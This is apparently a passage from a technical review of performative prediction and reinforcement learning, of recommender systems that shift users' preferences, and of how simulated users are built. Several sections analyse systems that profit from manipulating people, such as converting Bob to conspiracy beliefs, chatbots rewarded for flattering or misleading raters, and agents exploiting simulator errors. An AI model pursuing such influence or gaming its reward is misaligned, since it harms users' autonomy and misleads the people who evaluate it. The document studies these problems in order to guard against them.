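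Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by having the system choose randomly among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data that the mixture produced. They prove that if a *no-regret* algorithm (one whose average regret against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero) produces models *θ*₁ to *θ*_T, choosing among them with equal probability is stable up to an error of Regret(*T*)/*T*. The theorem requires no assumption about how people respond. In the alternating example, tossing a coin to choose between predictions of 0.49 and 0.5 gives an average error of 0.255, against 0.25 for the best single prediction in hindsight. The difference shrinks as the two predictions get closer.

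Farina and Perdomo conclude that common methods such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops. This is true in the sense that the system has no reason to keep switching models, but people may still change. In the click example, a platform could toss a coin for each person to decide whether to predict 0 or 1, which would give an error of 0.20. The pooled data would show a click rate of 50%, for which the best single prediction is 0.5, with an error of 0.25. The mixture therefore meets the definition of stability, although it consists entirely of self-fulfilling forecasts and ordinary retraining would not arrive at it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that if the original 2020 conditions hold, a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model. In the click example, that model could only predict 0.5, the accurate prediction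 with the highest error.

### Learners that discover their own influence

Ordinary retraining misses the gain at the extremes because each round treats the data as fixed, but small changes in training can remove this limitation. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve the algorithm's score. It is *hidden* if the algorithm would not learn to cause the shift even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

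Researchers built very small test problems in which any revealed incentive should show in an agent's behaviour. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present and previous choices. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only the immediate reward, so it should always defect, and agents trained with basic learning algorithms did.

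Many agents cooperated once Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. No individual learner looked ahead, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the learners were compared, so the procedure copied them. A company that runs several versions of a recommender for a month and keeps the most successful would select in much the same way. Even without such selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it also counted only immediate rewards. It usually repeated its last action, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included the benefit of having just cooperated.

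Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any later benefit from its actions goes to another learner. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in most of the small tests, but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The method also assumes that the copies do not influence each other, which would be hard to guarantee for users who talk to one another.

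Krueger and colleagues stress that auto-induced shift is not bad in itself. For example, when a collision warning works, the driver brakes and the predicted collision doesn't happen. They also distinguish between removing an incentive to change people's preferences and adding an incentive to keep those preferences the same. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

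### Policies that change their environment

A policy can have the same kind of influence as a prediction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both the transition function and the reward depend on the policy in use. In the reminder example, the user reacted to individual reminders according to two fixed rules, but here the rules change with the policy, as they did for the music listeners who used the "like" button differently after reading how the algorithm worked.

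A policy *π* is stable if it is the best policy for *M*(*π*), the environment it creates. A policy is optimal if it earns the most when each policy runs in the environment it creates. The stable and optimal policies can differ even with one state and two actions. Let *q* be the share of time the agent chooses action *a*. Action *a* earns 0.5 − *εq* and action *b* earns 0.5 + *εq*, as if *a* meant playing unfamiliar songs, *b* meant playing favourites, and hearing unfamiliar songs made a listener enjoy the favourites more. Whenever *q* is above zero, *b* earns more, so retraining leads the agent to play only favourites. This policy is stable and earns 0.5 per step, but choosing *a* a quarter of the time would earn 0.5 + *ε*/8. Foreseeing its influence helps the agent here too, but this time it leads to more variety.

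To guarantee convergence, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measure d*, which records how often it visits each state and takes each action, giving less weight to later visits. They assume that the rewards and the transition function change by at most *ε*ᵣ and *ε*ₚ times the change in *d*. They also subtract a penalty, (*λ*/2)‖*d*‖², which favours spreading visits evenly and so makes the policy react less abruptly to each change in the environment. With *S* states and a discount factor *γ*, by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay, repeated retraining converges if

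*λ* > 12*S*^(3/2)(2*ε*ᵣ + 5*Sε*ₚ)/(1 − *γ*)⁴.

This is a demanding condition. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, *λ* must be about two million, while the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. The penalty would be so large that the policy would hardly depend on the rewards. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Mandal and colleagues ran their experiments in a grid world where a second program responded smoothly to the first, with no people involved.

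*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extended the result to a class of problems with too many states to list, and bounded the distance between stable and optimal policies. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first method that provably reaches an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. It tries small changes to the policy, compares the rewards after the environment has responded, and moves towards the changes that earned more. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly, that every state occur often enough, and that a term rewarding randomness outweigh the environment's response. With people, every comparison would require deploying new policies and waiting for users to adapt.

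Chen and Huang call the optimal policy the desired one and the stable policy suboptimal, which is true by definition under the chosen reward. But in the click example, the optimal system manipulates the person most, so finding it is desirable only if the reward measures something worth having.

The most recent extension, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026), applies random mixtures to policies. A mixture is *globally* stable if no other policy would have earned more in the environments the mixture produced, and *locally* stable if no small adjustment would have. Mandal proves that a simple algorithm approaches local stability at a rate proportional to 1/√*T*, whatever the environment does. Unlike with predictions, global stability can be impossible even for mixtures.

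A two-step version of his counterexample shows why. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, one safe and one that ends the run without reward. The environment reacts to the policy by making safe whichever action the policy is less likely to choose twice in a row. The agent can do no better than toss a coin at each step, which succeeds a quarter of the time. But whatever mixture it uses, one of the two actions turns out to be safe in at least half of the runs, so in hindsight, always choosing that action would have succeeded at least half the time. The agent cannot discover this through small adjustments to its policy, because a slight shift towards one action gains as much in some runs as it loses in others.

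Mandal can still guarantee approximate global stability if every policy leads to nearly the same transition function, even if that function changes in sudden jumps. If the next-state probabilities differ from a reference by at most *ε*ₚ in total, the remaining gap is at most *γε*ₚ/(1 − *γ*)³. At a discount factor of 0.9 and *ε*ₚ = 0.01, that is 9 out of a possible 10, so the guarantee is weak for agents that count rewards far into the future. No such limit applies to changes in the reward, so the difficulty comes from people whose reactions alter what happens next.

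In all these results, a fixed map from policies to environments represents how people respond, and the response is usually immediate. Mandal's review includes a variant in which the environment adjusts gradually over several deployments, which is closer to how habits and tastes change.

### When the standard of judgement changes too

In performative reinforcement learning the reward may depend on the policy, but everyone agrees that more reward is better. That agreement is lost when a person's preferences shift, as Alice's did when her assistant soothed her worries about junk food. Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, ⟨*S*, *Θ*, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩, where *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. *Θ* is the set of possible conditions *θ* of the person's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each *θ* has its own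 reward function *R*_θ. The transition function *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ) gives the joint probability of the next state and condition, so an action can change both the world and how the person judges it.

Adding *h* to the state solved the reminder problem, but adding *θ* does not solve this one. The agent can then predict how preferences will change, but that does not determine which preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every reachable *θ*.

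In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. There are three obvious ways to choose which rating counts.

Under the current-preferences objective, the system adds up Bob's rating at each moment. The first conspiracy video scores −100 and every later one scores 100, so converting him gives a higher total from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to this objective. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after changing. A system with a long enough horizon will always cause the change if the person's average long-run reward would be higher after it than it could ever be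 without it.

*Final preferences.* The system lets Bob judge everything at the end. This gives it even more freedom, because the earlier Bob's objections no longer count, and it is rewarded for converting him even if there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward a chatbot for flattering or misleading the rater.

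A system that serves Bob's *initial preferences* uses his ratings from before it started. This protects him if he starts out sceptical. But if he already believes in conspiracies, the system will keep him a believer, and will draw him back if he begins to doubt. Such a system can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will urge him into poetry and keep him there, even though he rates every day at −10.

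Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives.

| Objective | What it maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Reward by the preferences the person would have developed without the system | Never helps people improve on that course, and can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Reward by current preferences, if these develop exactly as they would have without the system | Forbids all influence, including good influence, and often leaves little to do |
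| Myopic reward | Reward by current preferences at the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Reward by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still lead the person away from that set |
| ParetoUD | Gains that leave no possible set of preferences worse off than if the system did nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

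Giving a system a short reward horizon, as is commonly advised, rules out slow forms of influence but also hides delayed harms. A system that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, even if this later loses the user's trust. One that looks further ahead may avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, permits influence as long as both the person's earlier and later selves would approve, or at least not object. Bob's earlier and later selves disagree about every conspiracy video, so the system is not allowed to show him any.

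Carroll and colleagues argue that the story told about Bob affects which objective seems right. Hardly anyone thinks that conspiracy theories improved him. But if the videos were piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and later values, many people would want the system to persist, even though the numbers could be identical. So the mathematics alone cannot determine which objective is right. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designers know all the possible reward functions and how each action changes them. Real designers would have to learn both from behaviour, which makes the problem harder.

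### Limits on influence

If no objective is safe, designers could keep an imperfect one and limit how much the system may change people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes an influence budget of this kind. Δ(*t*) is the distance, at time *t*, between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy *π* and under a baseline policy *π*₀. The sum of these distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single distance may exceed a limit *δ*_max. Another of the paper's five proposed restrictions requires that the person, looking back at the end, not regret what happened, but a system could meet that requirement by changing the person so that they no longer regret it.

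A budget has the advantage of allowing some change without requiring designers to classify every change as good or bad. But the formula adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so one lasting change keeps using up the budget. If a person's liking for vegetables rises by 0.1 and stays there, a budget of 5 runs out after 50 days, even if the system does nothing more. Also, *δ*_max limits how far a person can be from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit how fast the person moves away from it.

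A third problem is that the formula compares averages. Suppose the baseline leaves a person with a click probability of 0.5, and the system tosses a coin to decide whether to push it to 0.2 or 0.8. The expected preference is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. A platform could divide its users into two opposed camps in this way without using any of the influence it is allowed. Comparing the full distributions of preferences would detect this.

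Kanwal and Tran say that doing as little as possible may be a suitable baseline where the main danger is manipulation, but that it protects existing preferences even when these result from addiction or discrimination. The system would also have to infer preferences it cannot observe and estimate how they would have developed under a policy it never used.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes removing the reward for influence instead of limiting how much influence occurs. It divides the state into a robust part *s* and a *delicate* part *z*, which covers things that are easy to influence badly and hard to specify a right value for, such as a person's political beliefs. The method aims to remove any incentive to control *z* while leaving the system free to pursue rewards in other ways. Carroll and colleagues consider this approach similar to the natural-shifts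 objective, which judges actions by the preferences a person would have had without the system's influence.

Suppose the person in the click example would click 20% of the time without the platform's influence. If the platform scores its predictions against that natural rate, the best prediction is 0.2, and moving it to 0 or 1 no longer improves the score. But the person still responds to the prediction and now clicks 32% of the time, so the influence remains even without the incentive. The proposal is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that a system with no incentive to change it will do little harm by accident. This may be plausible for firmly held beliefs, but less so for the attention or mood of someone who uses an app for hours a day. As with the influence budget, designers must also estimate what would have happened without the system, and there may be no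 data on that for a person who has used a recommender since childhood.

### When changing people is the purpose

Preventing influence would defeat the purpose of some systems. Carroll and colleagues give the examples of educational assistants and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in changing how people think. Kanwal and Tran go further and regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable. Schools deliberately teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. On this view, a tutor that leaves a pupil as indifferent to mathematics as before has partly failed at its job, without protecting the pupil's autonomy.

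The argument is strongest where there is an agreed goal other than the pupil's satisfaction, such as being able to solve equations. Most people would accept a tutor that makes lessons less pleasant for a while to reach that goal. The argument is weaker where the system's only evidence of success is that the changed person approves, because the converted Bob approves too.

How the change came about could help to tell the cases apart. Kanwal and Tran cite earlier research which found that mistaken popular theories can shape students' preferences about how to learn, and that correcting the mistakes changes those preferences. They propose that a system should at least never make people's factual errors worse. This rule would count against showing Bob conspiracy theories and would permit the tutor's explanations. It would not settle Derek's case, since he could know all the facts about a poet's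 life and still want that life.

For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor, instead of no tutor, as the baseline for the influence budget. The system could then change a pupil about as much as a good teacher would. But a program that made a pupil far more interested in mathematics than a human tutor could would also exceed the budget, because the formula measures only the size of the difference, not whether the pupil is better off.

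## How simulated users are built, and where their errors come from

Most of the theorems above assume a fixed map from policies to people's reactions. A developer who wants to train an agent before deployment has to build such a map, called a simulated user. The simulated user takes what the agent and the person have done so far and returns the person's next response, or a probability for each possible response.

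| Type | Input | What fitting minimises | Output | Adaptation it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Numbers describing the user, the items and recent events | Nothing, unless the developer fits some of the numbers | Click, rating or step count | Only what the developer wrote in |
| Fitted cognitive model | Past choices and rewards | Negative log-likelihood, over a few parameters | Probability of each choice | The kind its equations allow, at a fitted speed |
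| Cloned recurrent network | Past choices and rewards | Negative log-likelihood, over many parameters | Probability of each choice | Patterns that occur in the records |
| Adversarial imitation | Past interactions | How well a second network can tell simulated from real behaviour | Whole sequences of responses | Patterns that occur in the records |
| Role-playing language model | A persona, a history and instructions | Nothing beyond its general training | Message, rating or choice | Whatever the model infers from the prompt |
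| Fine-tuned language model | The conversation so far | Negative log-likelihood of real users' words | The user's next message | Changes within the recorded conversations |

### Rules written by hand

RecSim, a platform from Google, lets developers assemble a simulated user from separate models (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019). A user model samples users with various interests and habits, a choice model determines how they respond to a list of recommendations, and a transition model changes their interests or satisfaction afterwards. Researchers can model only the aspect of behaviour they care about and test which algorithms handle it well. High fidelity in every respect was not an explicit goal.

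*SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the rules in full. Each user and each item has a list of numbers, one per topic, and the relevance *x* of an item is the inner product of the two lists. The item's attractiveness is *c*/(1 + exp(−*k*(*x* − *m*))), an S-shaped curve, and the developer sets its range (*c*), steepness (*k*) and midpoint (*m*). The probability of a click is the item's attractiveness multiplied by the chance that the user looks far enough down the page to see it.

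Two further rules make the user adapt. If too many recently clicked items share a main topic, the user becomes bored and stops clicking, either on that topic or on everything, for a set number of steps, after which interest returns in full. Clicks also shift tastes. The new list of interests is *ω* times the old one plus (1 − *ω*) times the average of the items just clicked. With *ω* = 0.9, seven rounds of clicks on the same kind of item reduce the weight of the original tastes to 48%.

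The developer knows these rules exactly, so they can easily switch boredom off and see how the agent's results change. But the rules are assumptions about people, and some are easy to overlook. Karine and Marlin's simulated recipient has a disengagement risk as well as a habituation level. A message tailored to the wrong situation raises the risk by 0.4, and any other message lowers it by a tenth. If the risk rises above a threshold, the simulated person quits and all later rewards are zero. Sending no message leaves the risk unchanged, so the simulated person never recovers from a bad message just by being left alone. Deffayet and colleagues state that success in a simulator cannot guarantee success with live users.

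### Models fitted to recorded choices

Researchers write a cognitive model's equations by hand but estimate its parameters from data. In the simplest Q-learning model of a person, each option has a value *Q*, which changes by *α*(*r* − *Q*) after the person chooses the option and receives reward *r*. The person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(*βQ*). Researchers pick the learning rate *α* and the choice consistency *β* that make the recorded choices most probable.

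*Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) showed how such equations can fail. Its 101 participants, some healthy and some with depression or bipolar disorder, pressed one of two buttons to earn sweets or crackers. One button paid off more often, and the better button varied between 40-second blocks. After a reward, healthy participants and those with unipolar depression became less likely to press the same button again. Q-learning predicts the opposite for every *α* and *β*, because a reward always raises the value of the button that produced it.

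The alternative was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It took in the last choice and its reward and returned a probability for each button. A network like this is a *behavioural clone*, and its training minimises

*L*(*φ*) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log *p*_φ(*u*ᵢₜ | *H*ᵢₜ),

where *φ* stands for the network's parameters, *u*ᵢₜ for person *i*'s choice at step *t*, and *H*ᵢₜ for everything that came before. When the person is responding to an agent, *H*ᵢₜ also includes the agent's latest action. The loss is large whenever the network gave a low probability to what the person actually did. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one network for each of the three groups. The networks reproduced the tendency to switch after a reward, and predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than the fitted equations did, including two more flexible sets that could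 also produce the switching. Later researchers trained agents on clones of people playing games, including group games.

Cloning trains a network only on histories that real people produced. In *adversarial imitation*, the simulated user generates whole sequences, and a second network, the discriminator *D*, learns to distinguish them from real ones by maximising E_real[log *D*] + E_sim[log(1 − *D*)]. The simulated user is rewarded for sequences that the discriminator classifies as real, which pushes it to stay realistic after many steps, when its own earlier responses have become its input. Corecco, Piatti and colleagues note in *SUBER* (2024) that the developers of VirtualTaobao, a simulated shopping site of this type, later tested their recommender online.

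### Language models in the user's place

The simulator SUBER uses a language model to play the user. For a test of film recommendations, Corecco and colleagues had a model write the personas. One is a 37-year-old detective who collects compact discs, likes romance and horror, and dislikes action and comedy. The prompt contains this description, some of her past ratings and the film the agent recommended. The model returns a rating from 1 to 10, which the agent receives as its reward.

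SUBER can imitate changing tastes by adding random noise to a rating before storing it. The noise doesn't depend on what the agent recommended, so it represents passive change, and the agent cannot learn from it how to cause or prevent a shift in taste. The agent can influence a simulated user only through the stored ratings, which appear in later prompts. The language model's general training determines whether ten horror films in a row make the detective rate the eleventh lower.

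To build a fine-tuned simulator, the developer applies the cloning loss to the words in real conversations, adjusting the model to give a higher probability to each word the user wrote, given everything before it. The model learns to write like the users in the records, but it can't learn how those people changed between one conversation and the next unless the developer links their conversations together. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured a considerable gap between language-model users and people, and found the simulated users too uniform and too cooperative.

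### Training against a frozen simulator

Once the simulated user exists, training usually follows the same loop.

1. The developer fits the parameters *φ* and freezes them.
2. An episode begins with a fresh simulated user and an empty history.
3. At each step, the agent chooses an action from its policy *π*_θ. The program draws a response from *p*_φ, works out the reward and adds everything to the history.
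4. After a batch of episodes, the program adjusts the agent's parameters *θ*, and only those, to increase the expected total reward.
5. When the reward stops rising, the developer tries the policy on real people.

The simulated user's behaviour can still change when *φ* is frozen. A cloned network's memory continues to change during an episode, so the network can habituate if the people in the records did. But nothing that happens in the loop can correct a mistake in *φ*.

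### Small errors over a long horizon

The *simulation lemma* limits how far a simulator's forecast can be from the truth. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor *γ*. Suppose the same policy runs with the real user and with the simulated one. In every state, the expected rewards differ by at most *ε*_R, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most *ε*_T, added up over all next states. The total discounted rewards *V* and *V̂* then satisfy

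|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ *ε*_R/(1 − *γ*) + *γε*_T/(2(1 − *γ*)²).

If *ε*_T = 0.02, the simulator puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states. That 1% counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. The original lemma assumes that a fresh 1% can go wrong at every step without end, which eventually adds up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, and get the smallest bound that always holds:

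|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ 1/(1 − *γ*) − (1 − *ε*_R)/(1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*_T/2)).

With a perfect reward model (*ε*_R = 0), the bounds are as follows.

| Discount factor | Probability misplaced per step | Highest possible total | Original bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 10 | 4.5 | 3.10 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

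In the worst case, the simulated user never deletes an app that the real user has a 1% chance of deleting each day. If the agent earns a reward of 1 for each day the user keeps the app, and the discount factor *γ* is 0.99, the expected total discounted reward is 100 with the simulated user and 50.3 with the real one. A one-week pilot with a few dozen people could easily miss the difference.

The policy that performs best in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 1% of the probability misplaced, twice the bound is 1.65 out of a maximum return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99.5 out of 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing. Agents that must account for slow changes in people need long horizons, where the guarantee is weakest.

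The error in the lemma grows quadratically with the horizon 1/(1 − *γ*) in absolute terms, but linearly when measured against the highest possible total reward, which itself grows with the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic rate, and Jiang (2024) gives the linear one in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

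Jiang's version also replaces the error in the worst state with the mean error in the next-state probabilities, taken over the states and actions that the policy would meet with the real user. The error in the predicted total reward is at most *V*_max/(1 − *γ*) times this mean, where *V*_max is the highest possible total. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) gives a further version for a fixed number of steps. In that version, an error matters only to the extent that it changes the predicted future reward, so a simulated user can have the wrong taste in music without harming a reminder app.

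### Data that stop short of where the agent goes

Fitting makes the error small on average over the old policy's data, but the lemma requires it to be small in the situations the new policy reaches. Jiang points out that a small error on the old data guarantees this only if those data contain a reasonable share of every situation the new policy will reach. Otherwise the result is extrapolation error.

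Suppose the reminder app described earlier has so far sent one reminder a week. Six days without a reminder restore most of the user's responsiveness, so *h* is about 0.96 whenever a reminder goes out, and the recorded response rate is about 0.48. A simulator without habituation that responds to every reminder with probability 0.48 fits these records almost perfectly. The table compares its long-run predictions with the truth.

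| Schedule | Predicted responses per day | True responses per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Every third day | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| Every second day | 0.240 | 0.147 |
| Every day | 0.481 | 0 |

The simulator's predictions get less accurate the further the schedule is from the recorded one, and the error is largest for daily reminders, the schedule predicted to get the most responses. An agent trained on this simulator will therefore send reminders daily. The simulator predicts 24 responses in 50 days, but the agent will get 1.67, fewer than the 3.87 it would have got with weekly reminders.

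A more flexible model would hardly help. The only sign of habituation in the weekly records is a drop in the response rate from 0.50 for the first reminder to 0.48 for later ones, and detecting it reliably would take thousands of users. Even then, many explanations would fit. For example, a user might lose all responsiveness after each reminder and regain 43% of the missing part each day. That user would also answer later weekly reminders 48% of the time, but would answer almost none after the first if they came daily.

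Records can also mislead about actions they do contain, if people choose which responses to leave. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, compared ratings that users of a Yahoo music service chose to give with ratings of randomly selected items. The top score made up 24.6% of the voluntary ratings but only 2.6% of the ratings of random items. If a fifth of listeners would give a song 5 and the rest would give it 1, its true average is 1.8. But if the fans are ten times as likely to rate it, the recorded average is about 3.9, and a simulated user based on such records will give nearly everything a high rating. Before building the simulator, Huang and colleagues correct for the chance that each rating was observed. They also judge a simulator by the policy trained on it, and found that uncorrected biases led to worse policies.

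### Optimisation against the simulator's mistakes

Training searches for the policies that score highest in the simulator, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. Suppose 100 policies are all truly worth 10, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest will be about 12.5. With 10,000 such policies, it will be about 13.9. Searching more policies therefore widens the gap between estimated and true value, even if the simulator stays the same.

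Language models acting as simulated users often make systematic mistakes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that they may agree with an assistant's errors, so that training rewards the assistant for winning approval instead of completing the task. Its remedy is to train the simulator as well, so that it behaves more like real users. This removes the mistakes that a comparison with real conversations can reveal, but the assistant may still find others.

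### A good fit can hide a wrong effect

A simulator's *predictive fit* is how accurately it predicts responses recorded under the old policy. Its accuracy *under intervention* is how accurately it predicts what would happen if the agent took a different action in the same situation. Statisticians write *p*(*u* | *a*) for the probability of response *u* in cases where action *a* happened to occur, and *p*(*u* | do(*a*)) for its probability when somebody imposes *a*. These probabilities can differ whenever the old policy chose its actions for a reason that also affects the response.

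Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, show that this can go wrong even if the model observes everything. In their example, a ball is at position *y*, and a push *a* moves it to *y* + *a* on average. The policy that generated the records steers the ball towards 62.5 with pushes of *a* = (62.5 − *y*)/15, plus a little noise. Under this policy *y* is roughly 62.5 − 15*a*, so the next position is also roughly 62.5 − 14*a*. Both formulas fit the records about equally well, but the first correctly predicts that increasing the push by 1 moves the ball 1 further, while the second predicts that it moves the ball 14 back. Standard training produced a model that got the direction of the effect wrong. An app that sends more reminders to people who walk less would produce similar records, in which reminders seem to make people walk less.

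The same thing happened with data from a food-delivery platform. Staff had offered couriers higher allowances when few were available. A standard model fitted the records well but predicted that higher allowances would reduce the number of orders delivered, so the best policy in that simulator would have been to abolish them. Chen and colleagues developed a method that gives extra weight to data points where the model's output differs from the records, to prepare the model for policies that would expose its errors. The resulting model predicted that allowances help. It also did better on data from randomised trials, where the size of the allowance did not depend on how many couriers were available. The platform later tested a policy based on this model.

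Language models can confuse the effect of a detail in a prompt with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini, in the role of a shopper, whether it would buy each of 40 groceries at prices from zero to twice the normal level. About 1,000 people answered the same questions. People chose to buy less often as prices rose, but the model chose to buy more often at first and then less often. When the researchers had the model fill in details that the prompt left open, it assumed that a higher price came with a higher price at the last purchase and higher prices for competing products. Similarly, a prompt that mentions five reminders in a week could lead a model to assume that the user ignored the first four.

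Adding demographic details to the prompt only partly helped. Specifying everything else, such as competitors' prices, makes a simulated shopper focus on those facts more than a real shopper would. When Gui and Toubia described the experiment's design in the prompt, results improved for every model they tested.

### When the policy changes the person's rule

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that models fitted to past data cannot show what a new economic policy would do, however well they forecast. People base their decisions on what they expect, and their expectations depend on the policy. In the notation of the cloning loss, *φ* is a function *φ*(*π*) of the policy in force, not a constant.

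One of his examples concerns inflation. When sellers see their own prices rise, they cannot immediately tell whether demand for their goods has increased or all prices have. They therefore produce more whenever inflation is higher than they expected. If inflation averages 2%, output in the records will be consistently higher in years of higher inflation. But if a government keeps inflation at 5% to exploit this relationship, sellers come to expect 5% and output returns to normal.

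More data of the old kind cannot correct this error. Suppose the weekly app had occasionally sent reminders on two consecutive days, so that the records covered this case. People who know that the app will now remind them every day may turn off its notifications, which they had no reason to do after an occasional second reminder. The same action in the same state would then produce a different response. Some econometricians have found little evidence that this mechanism is what makes forecasting models fail in practice, so its importance has to be established case by case.

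Lucas thought people's reactions would be predictable mainly when the policy was a rule they knew and understood. In principle, a developer could explain several policies to people and estimate *φ*(*π*) from how they respond to each. The experiment in which music listeners read different descriptions of an algorithm did this on a small scale.

Another response is to simulate people who work out new behaviour for themselves. In *The AI Economist* (2021), simulated workers learn by reinforcement while a planner changes their tax rates, and the system recovered a known optimal tax in simple economies. The paper concludes that the Lucas critique does not apply. The workers do adapt to each tax policy, but their preferences and way of learning are still assumptions that may not match real people. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues more cautiously that language models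 are less exposed to the critique because they can reason about changed circumstances. The grocery experiment shows the limits of this argument, since the model responded to the changed price but also changed circumstances that should have stayed the same.

### Averages over unlike people

Suppose half of all users answer each reminder with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. A simulator that answers every reminder with probability 0.5 matches the overall response rate, but it predicts that 3% of users will ignore five reminders in a row, when the true figure is 30%. An agent trained on it would be unprepared for the large group of users who hardly ever respond.

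Differences between people can also look like adaptation. If the unresponsive half gradually delete the app, the response rate among the remaining users rises from 0.5 towards 0.9, although nobody has changed. A clone with a memory predicts better than a plain average, because it can use five ignored reminders to predict that a sixth will probably fail. But it may not distinguish a user who was always unresponsive from one who stopped responding because of the reminders, and only the second would benefit from a break from them.

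Averaging can produce simulated users in states that no real user could be in. If half the users delete the app after an irritating message and the other half keep it, a model trained to minimise squared error predicts a value halfway between deleted and kept. Jiang points out more generally that such models need not get the probabilities right, which the simulation lemma requires, and cites earlier work in which models of images generated configurations that the real system could never produce.

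Using a separate model for each group reduces the problem but may not remove it. The networks of Dezfouli and colleagues predicted individual choices best, but when the networks played the game by themselves, they favoured the better button less strongly than people did. In the healthy group, the estimated preference was 0.19 for the network and 0.27 for the participants. This may be because a single network represented 34 people with different strategies.

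### Remedies and their costs

A developer can fit an *ensemble* of simulators, using different samples of users or different starting values. The agent then trains on a randomly chosen simulator in each episode, or loses some reward wherever the simulators disagree. This multiplies the computation and reveals only errors that the simulators do not share. If none of them includes habituation, they will all predict about 0.48 responses a day under daily reminders, and the developer could mistake their agreement for evidence that the prediction is correct.

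A *randomised simulator* varies its assumptions during training. In their main experiment, Karine and Marlin redraw the speeds of habituation and recovery at the start of each episode, from a range of 25% either side of the standard values. This protects against errors within that range, but only in the assumptions the developer thought to vary. The schedule the agent learns also depends on its objective. Suppose half the simulated users habituate as in the reminder example and the other half never do. Over 50 days, daily reminders get 1.67 responses from the first group and 25 from the second, an average of 13.3. Reminders every second day get 7.76 and 12.5, an average of 10.1. An agent that maximises the average would still choose daily reminders, while one that maximises the worst case would choose every second day. An agent with a memory could do better than either by starting with daily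 reminders and sending fewer to users whose responses decline.

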